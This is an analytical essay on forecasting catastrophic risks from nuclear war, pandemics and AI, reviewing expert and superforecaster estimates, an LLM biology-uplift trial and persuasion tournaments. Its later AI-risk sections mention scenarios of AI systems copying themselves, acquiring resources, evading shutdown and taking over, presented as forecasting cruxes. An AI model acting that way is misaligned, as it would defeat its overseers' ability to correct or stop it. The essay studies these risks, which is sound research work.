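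A close call is better evidence of safety when whatever prevented disaster was designed to do so and would work again in a crisis. The eroded seals on the Space Shuttle don't meet this standard, because they were not designed to erode. Several nuclear incidents meet it only in part, because the final barrier was one person's judgment. These incidents are a good reason to reject the claim that the risk is negligible, but they don't show whether a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis has a 2% or a 30% chance of ending in nuclear use. Some incidents also remain secret, and forecasters cannot tell whether those would raise or lower the estimate.

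Close calls can also change the risk that follows. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye argues that the coin-toss comparison is misleading because the tosses are not independent. In his view, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline. Participants in the 2024 survey disagreed about whether an accidental nuclear detonation would also reduce later risk. If one happened before 2030, 49% of the experts would raise their forecast of catastrophe, while roughly 15% of all participants would lower theirs because they expected the accident to frighten governments into acting.

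### Hellman and Cerf

Hellman debated the value of such estimates with Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols, in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Hellman rules out a risk of 10% a year because the world had gone about 60 years without nuclear use. He rules out 0.1% because it would mean that deterrence could last around 1,000 years, a period in which he extrapolates there would be about ten crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis and 100 lesser ones. He settles on 1% a year, accurate to within a factor of ten, which gives a child born today worse than even odds of avoiding nuclear war over a lifetime.

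The upper limit rests on a sound base-rate argument, but the lower limit depends on how dangerous the crises are. If only crises on the scale of Cuba carried any risk, a yearly hazard of 0.1% would give each one a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war. Hellman thinks the true figure is higher. Someone who thinks leaders usually draw back might put the chance at 2%, which makes the hazard 0.02% a year. Hellman's 2008 model allowed figures that low, and eight decades without nuclear use can't rule them out.

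Cerf objected to using any number, though he did not challenge the 1% itself. He argued that mathematical arguments confuse many people and that advocates can twist estimates to suit their conclusions. He preferred Hellman's comparison, in which a man wearing an explosive vest sits down next to you and says that the buttons that detonate it are in Washington and Moscow. You would leave at once, without calculating anything. Cerf also described close calls that he attributed to luck, and argued that any risk of global nuclear war above zero is unacceptable.

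The two men therefore agreed about the danger and the need to reduce it, but disagreed about whether people have to know the size of a risk before they will act on it. Cerf may be right about what moves the public, but governments that reduce one danger often increase another or leave less money for a third, and they can't weigh these effects without some idea of their size. Because Hellman gave a number, readers can check his reasoning and see that his lower limit is weak. A claim that the risk is unacceptable is much harder to check.

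Hellman raised his estimate the following year in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022). He compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber gun, those risks are about 1.2% and 17% a year. Even at the higher rate, there was a 58% chance that the next three years of fighting would pass without nuclear use, as they did.

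### Samotsvety and Scoblic

In March 2022, a dispute over a much narrower question showed more precisely where two forecasts differed. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with an excellent tournament record, and several others estimated the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. J. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy at the think tank New America, wrote a critique with his own estimates.

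| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| If so, an informed resident has failed to leave | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of death within a month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | 15 |

Both sides multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, and both used base rates for the first step. One member of Samotsvety began with Laplace's rule, counted from 1953, and halved the result because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. This gave 0.06% for the month, close to the group's answer. Scoblic said a nuclear war had no useful precedent, so he began with a conventional war between Russia and NATO. He estimated a 5% chance of such a war within a year, partly because Russia and NATO had long avoided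 direct combat, and a 25% chance that it would become nuclear if it happened.

They also disagreed about the starting estimate. Luisa Rodríguez had put the risk at 0.38% a year in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*. Samotsvety thought this too high for the years after the Cold War, because governments had new ways to calm a crisis and had learnt from close calls. Scoblic replied that the method they cited, the hotline, dates from 1963, and that the lessons would help only if Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had learnt them. He would have raised the figure to 0.65%, since most arms control agreements between the two countries had collapsed. Samotsvety then pointed out that Rodríguez had taken a simple average of other people's estimates, and that the geometric mean of the odds would give 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his figure somewhat.

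Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had assumed that residents would flee only after nuclear war had started on the Continent, while Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave on earlier warnings. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance of escaping. With Samotsvety's 25% for that step, his total falls to about 130 in a million, and most of the remaining gap comes from their different estimates of the chance that London is hit.

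That figure depends on whether leaders can limit a nuclear war once it has begun, which strategists have argued about since the early Cold War. Scoblic thought they probably could not. He noted that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, that each side has an incentive to fire before it loses its weapons, and that the general in charge of American nuclear forces said in 2018 that their annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The exercise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a drill for nuclear forces has to include their use. Samotsvety expected opportunities to de-escalate at each step and thought Russia would hesitate to hit a country able to destroy Moscow.

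With so little evidence, Scoblic and Samotsvety also disagreed about what odds to give if they knew nothing. Scoblic considered even odds reasonable before looking at the details. Samotsvety listed four outcomes (a one-off accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe, and escalation to places such as London) and said a forecaster who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that anyone could divide the limited outcomes more finely, into one battlefield, one region and so on, and make a large war seem as unlikely as they wished. He was right, but his even odds also depend on dividing the outcomes into just two. Forecasters are as free to choose how they divide the outcomes as they are to choose a reference class.

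In an October 2022 update, Samotsvety estimated a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, but that was the likely outcome even at 16%, so it does little to show whether 2% would have been a better estimate.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Scoblic quoted James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear escalation, as saying that the probability of nuclear use was "so uncertain, I can't even estimate the order of magnitude". But in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) argue that estimating the probabilities of specified events can help governments understand and manage escalation.

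In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026), experts working with the Open Nuclear Network and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%. They put it at 3.4% if the United States stationed nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it did not. They estimated that if China took control of Taiwan, the chance of such a deployment would be 38% and the chance of nuclear use 2.0%. Weighting 3.4% and 1.1% by the chances of deployment and no deployment also gives 2.0%, so in these forecasts a Chinese takeover raises the risk only by making deployment more likely. That seems too simple, because a war over the island could turn nuclear without any new weapons in the region.

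Hu and colleagues describe deployment as a driver of the risk, but conditional forecasts alone can't establish that. Washington would be most likely to send nuclear weapons to Asia when it already feared a war, so some of the increase to 3.4% may reflect the crisis behind the decision. To address this problem in their policy questions, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the effects of a policy itself and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries.

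## Natural outbreaks as a guide to engineered pandemics

Forecasters of pandemics can draw on about 2,500 years of written records, while forecasters of nuclear war have 81 years of data. But the recorded plagues arose naturally, and many people who worry about a pandemic that could kill billions expect it to come from an engineered pathogen, meaning one that people have altered or built. Scientists know of no pandemic that certainly began with such a pathogen, although they still dispute whether a laboratory accident started COVID-19.

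### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics caused most of the deaths. On their central estimates, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed 29% of humanity and the Black Death in the fourteenth killed 35%. No other epidemic on the list killed as much as a tenth of humanity. Two such events in about 2,450 years is a rate of 0.08% a year, which implies a 6% chance of another by 2100.

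Two events are too few for a reliable rate, so statisticians fit a curve to epidemics of all sizes to estimate how often the largest occur. They often choose a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is 1, epidemics ten times as large are ten times as rare. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and estimated an *α* of about 0.62, which makes epidemics ten times as large only about four times as rare.

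When *α* is below 1, the average of the curve is infinite, because size grows faster than probability shrinks. A real pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the toll at the world's population, 7.7 billion. This gave an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with a recorded average of 4.9 million. The recorded average is probably too low because a list of 72 epidemics will usually miss the rarest and largest ones. They still found an *α* below 1 after randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, and after dropping up to seven epidemics. But they had only 25 epidemics to fit, so the margin of error is wide, and they concede that more data could give a finite average.

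The estimated risk also depends on the choice of curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same list almost equally well. The paper's log-normal fit implies that about 1 in 400 epidemics on such a list would kill more than a billion people, while its power-law fit implies about 1 in 60. Both curves are compatible with the one epidemic in 72 that killed more than 100 million, and no known epidemic has killed more than a billion.

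In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues measured each epidemic by its intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective drugs ended many later epidemics. The curve they fitted to the intensities also has a power-law tail, with an *α* of 0.71. They assumed that the curve's shape has stayed the same, but let the number of new epidemics vary from year to year, since it had varied ninefold.

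To get a yearly risk, they combine the curve with the rate at which epidemics start. The curve implies that about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920, which killed 0.57% of humanity a year. Around 1918, when new epidemics were frequent, the average wait for one that intense would have been 181 years. In the two decades to 2019, epidemics started about once every three years, so the average wait would be 879 years.

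People still often quote a wait of 400 years, which is what Marani and colleagues first published. The journal printed *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected article gives much lower risks:

| Estimate | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 400 years | 879 years |
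| Average wait for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 within 100 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same chance if new epidemics start three times as often | 76% | 44% |

They used eight times COVID-19's observed intensity because modelling suggested that, without restrictions, the disease would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Both versions use the same fitted curve, so the risk more than halved with no change in the estimated sizes of epidemics. The summary box of the corrected article still gives the old 38%.

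In a conference abstract written before the correction, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that would kill most of humanity. They estimated an average wait of less than 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. But the most intense epidemic in their record killed less than 1% of humanity a year. Their estimate holds only if the curve keeps its shape at intensities up to nearly a hundred times greater.

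### What has changed since the record began

Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, objects to earlier analyses that treated the near absence of vast natural pandemics from history as proof that they are rare. He argues that the historical data have selection biases and that the causes of pandemics have changed. He concludes that the risk is more uncertain than the record suggests, and could be higher or lower.

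Some known changes lower the risk and others raise it. Antibiotics can now treat plague, the bacterial disease that caused both the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. But aircraft can carry an infection around the world in a day, and cities are far larger. The tripled rate in the table comes from evidence that environmental change is causing more diseases to pass from animals to people.

The average death toll from past outbreaks can depend heavily on how forecasters count old epidemics. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate that outbreaks since 1918 have killed 3.3 million people a year on average, after adjusting for population growth. The 1918 influenza alone raises that figure almost tenfold, and it struck before antibiotics existed. Forecasters who include it at full weight assume that modern medicine would have made little difference, but dropping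 it means assuming that nothing comparable can happen again.

Simulations can use the historical record while allowing for such changes. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues generated artificial outbreaks with a computer model that allows for factors such as global travel. The Center for Global Development explains that past data work well for frequent epidemics, while the simulations fill in the rare and very large ones, as they do in forecasts of floods and earthquakes. In effect, the model supplies an inside view of events too rare to have a reliable base rate. It still describes diseases that emerge and spread by known routes, and biotechnology could add a new route.

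### Three ways to estimate the risk of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the chance that biological weapons or engineered pathogens would cause human extinction. They used three methods and applied one to both terrorism and war. The table converts their results to a chance per century.

| Method | Starting point | Chance of extinction per century |
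|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Laboratory pathogens | Estimated risk of a pandemic from research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | Death tolls of past attacks | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from war | Death tolls of past wars | 1 in 20,000 |

For their laboratory estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started with a risk assessment in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to cover research in other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary" and very conservative.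 With 1 in 100 instead, the top of the range for extinction risk would be 0.8% per century, within a factor of three of the survey's estimate.

The terrorism estimate uses a power law with an *α* of 0.5, taken from earlier research on chemical and biological attacks. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 1 divided by the square root of 5 billion, or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would end in human extinction. For wars they used an *α* of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They attributed a tenth of the wars that kill 5 billion people to biological weapons, and again assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

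This extrapolates much further beyond the data than the epidemic curves do. Among the 42 incidents of biological terrorism they cite from 1972 to 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, causing five deaths. The worst biological attack in their data, by Japan in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people. The extrapolation therefore reaches a death toll more than 100,000 times that of any attack in the record. Lowering *α* from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the terrorism estimate ninefold. An attack that kills billions would also need a disease that spreads by itself, so it may not belong on the same curve as a poisoning or contaminated letters.

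The survey's estimate is at least 140 times higher than the others, partly because its respondents could take future technology into account. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could let many more people build advanced weapons, which the respondents may have had in mind. But the survey was informal, nobody tested how good the respondents were at estimating probabilities, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried than most. Choosing between 1 in 50 and 1 in 7,000 therefore mostly means forecasting biotechnology, and past attacks provide little evidence about that.

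If we give the survey even a 5% chance of being right and the terrorism estimate 95%, the combined risk is 0.11% per century, about eight times the terrorism estimate alone.

According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the 2008 respondents gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 and a 10% chance that an engineered one would. They put the chance of extinction at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. They therefore considered engineered pandemics twice as likely as natural ones to kill more than a billion people, but 40 times as likely to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 0.01% from natural pandemics and 3% from engineered ones, a ratio of 300.

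In the 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts rated the danger from engineered pathogens higher than superforecasters did. As with nuclear war, the two groups disagreed much more about the chance of extinction than about the chance that a tenth of humanity would die, so their main disagreement was over whether a terrible pandemic could kill everyone.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give arguments on both sides of whether a disease could cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape every countermeasure, and very deadly diseases often spread less well. But some diseases have been extremely lethal and others have spread almost universally, and engineers might combine the two traits. European diseases killed between 86% and 98% of some Native American peoples, but the only mammal species they list as lost to disease is a rat on Christmas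 Island. These cases show that disease can destroy whole communities, but they don't provide a frequency of extinction for a species of 8 billion people with laboratories and governments.

### Adding AI to the forecast

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might change the risk. For its study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people.

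The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. When Forecasting Research Institute staff asked about safeguards, the experts expected stronger protections in AI systems, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, to remove most of the increase.

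Cirillo and Taleb's list includes eight epidemics that began between 1899 and 2020 and killed at least 100,000 people each, a rate of about 6.6% a year. Most of them were plainly natural, so the experts could not have taken their 0.3% directly from this record. To get from 6.6% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 1.5%, they had to judge what people might do and how much an AI system would help those people.

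A conditional forecast should become an ordinary forecast once its condition is met. By 2025 language models were already outperforming experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Yet when the institute surveyed another group later that year, the median for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The groups were different, and models may not have had all the capabilities that the earlier study listed. Forecasters may also have doubted that models with high test scores would be much help in a real laboratory.

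### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that doubt in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

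Four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and with only nine successes the trial could not have detected a small effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Four successes in 77 are about eight times as probable if AI left the success rate at 6% as if it doubled the rate to 12%, but only 1.7 times as probable as if it raised the rate to 8.4%.

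That modest improvement is close to the 1.4-fold increase (range 0.74 to 2.62) that Hong and colleagues estimated when they pooled all the tasks after the trial. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks and got further through most procedures. But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most specific advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

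In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe what the Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters expected before seeing these results.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
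| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know this work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were too small to be sure of the ranking, and a single trial is weak grounds for preferring generalists.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change for a group that had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a later trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median rose to 0.7%, so forecasters thought a fivefold gain in novices' success would only about double the original 0.3% risk.

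That response makes sense on the inside view, because the trial measured one step in a causal pathway. Someone also has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid being stopped, and the pathogen then has to spread. The trial provides no evidence about those steps, or about how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

On the outside view, the trial provides an observed frequency from a sizeable group of people attempting the work, which the subject had lacked. But the trial used mid-2025 models, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Most of the forecasters expected slow change. Their median forecast for novices with AI was a 7% success rate if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. A trial with current models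 would show whether laboratory success is rising too.

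## What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two long projects to see whether people who disagree about a forecast move closer together when they explain their reasons to one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war, disease, AI and other dangers. In April and May 2023, it had 22 people argue about AI alone. Both times, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

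### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 forecasters, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (A forum post, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swaps the two numbers.) The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists who study threats to humanity at think tanks.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in the same teams. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

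The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts. For the distant questions, they asked participants to predict other participants' answers and rewarded those who came closest. They also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and extinction means one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, as in the nuclear questions. The table gives the median forecasts. In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI specialists.

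| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and experts about 25%. Unlike in the nuclear forecasts, the two groups roughly agreed about how bad a catastrophe would be, so they disagreed mainly about how likely one was.

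Their forecasts of AI's near future were much closer. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025.)

The first report on the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when a question is too distant for a bad score to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated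 how high other people's long-range forecasts about AI would be.

The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's forecasts is a clearer mistake, because the organisers could check it. Bayes' theorem does not require people with very different priors to agree after four months of discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the tournament, make the same point about the 2023 debate, whose participants started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussion.

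In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risks. This could mean that people with good judgment worry less. It could also follow almost automatically if people assume that others think much as they do, because those with typical views would then guess best, and the typical forecast of extinction was low.

Several readers and participants blamed the lack of agreement on the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for extinction by AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird recalled that his team posted fewer comments over the months. Peter McCluskey, another participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the organisers' account of their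 sample suggests that such people did take part, so he may not have met them. He also admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

### Eight weeks on AI

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to answer these complaints. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of these concerned participants, and a wider search found others. Because the organisers chose both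 groups for their opinions, the study cannot show how common either opinion is.

The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Each skeptic also had an hour-long call with a member of the concerned group every two weeks. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The organisers stepped in when exchanges turned combative. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this century may be the most important in history, and most attended three question sessions with people who work on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

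The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, since a world in which AI systems ruled billions of people would not count.

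| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move toward the other side. Forecasts also varied within each group, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how close some members of the two groups were. The most worried skeptic finished at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group finished at 2.4%.

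Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Only some of these changes came from the debate. Three cited how governments and the public reacted to AI in the spring of 2023, just after the release of the language model GPT-4. One had found that humans' arrival was less deadly for other species than expected. Another went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without killing everyone, a change that hardly reflects less worry about AI. The sixth gave no reason.

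Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% out of concern about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control but would not yet be clearly superior to humans. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, saw perhaps a 50% chance that events of the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upward. A forecast is already too low if the forecaster expects it to rise, so this skeptic multiplied it by ten. The skeptic later, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", raised it tenfold again.

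The organisers also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. This narrows the gap from a factor of more than 150 to 32. Doubts about whether a disaster could kill the last few survivors therefore explain part of the gap, but a large disagreement remains.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about what counts as good evidence on any subject.

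### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The concerned group correctly reported the skeptics' view that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's view that AI is advancing fast, that making it safe is a difficult technical problem, and that companies have reasons to be careless. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned group were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

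The two sides did not describe each other's arguments perfectly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics instead credited them with an argument for caution about unlikely but terrible outcomes, which the concerned group stressed much less. This was a misreading, because people who put the risk at 20% do not consider the outcome unlikely. Only a few concerned participants mentioned the skeptics' argument that the dangers would take longer than this century to arrive.

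Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The two groups could repeat most of each other's arguments, so they did not disagree simply because they were unaware of them, but each had missed or misstated a point that the other considered central.

### Events by 2030

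If the groups disagreed only about what AI would be like in 2030, they should agree about the risk once they assume the same answer. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

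The table gives the medians for six events. The groups initially put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and 0.10%. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
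| Superforecasters' median risk of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |

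The groups disagreed about how likely many of these events were, but agreeing about that would not have brought their forecasts together. If testers found the dangerous abilities in the first row, the groups' median forecasts would be 25% and 1%. If testers did not find them, the medians would be about 23% and 0.10%.

The median person in each group would not change their forecast if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release, or if AI became a partisan issue, even though these subjects dominate public debate.

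Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median skeptic would not change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views was no reason to follow them. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference. They suggest that people expect their peers to change their minds only in response to good evidence, but don't expect the same of people whose reasoning they already distrust.

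### Measuring a crux

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Both use a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

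This measure shows how many points someone who believes *p* expects to lose by forecasting *q* instead, if a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Because of the logarithm, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points, which matters when half the participants have forecasts near zero.

Let *U* be the existential catastrophe and *C* the crux event. The value of information is

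P(*C*) × KL(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*)).

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a skeptic they call Blake, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. Their crux is whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

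| | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael's value of information is 0.0032, using base-10 logarithms. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 22.9% chance could expect to learn at most 0.234, by finding out for certain whether it will happen. The crux is therefore worth about 1.4% of a perfect answer to Yael, and only about 0.01% of one to Blake.

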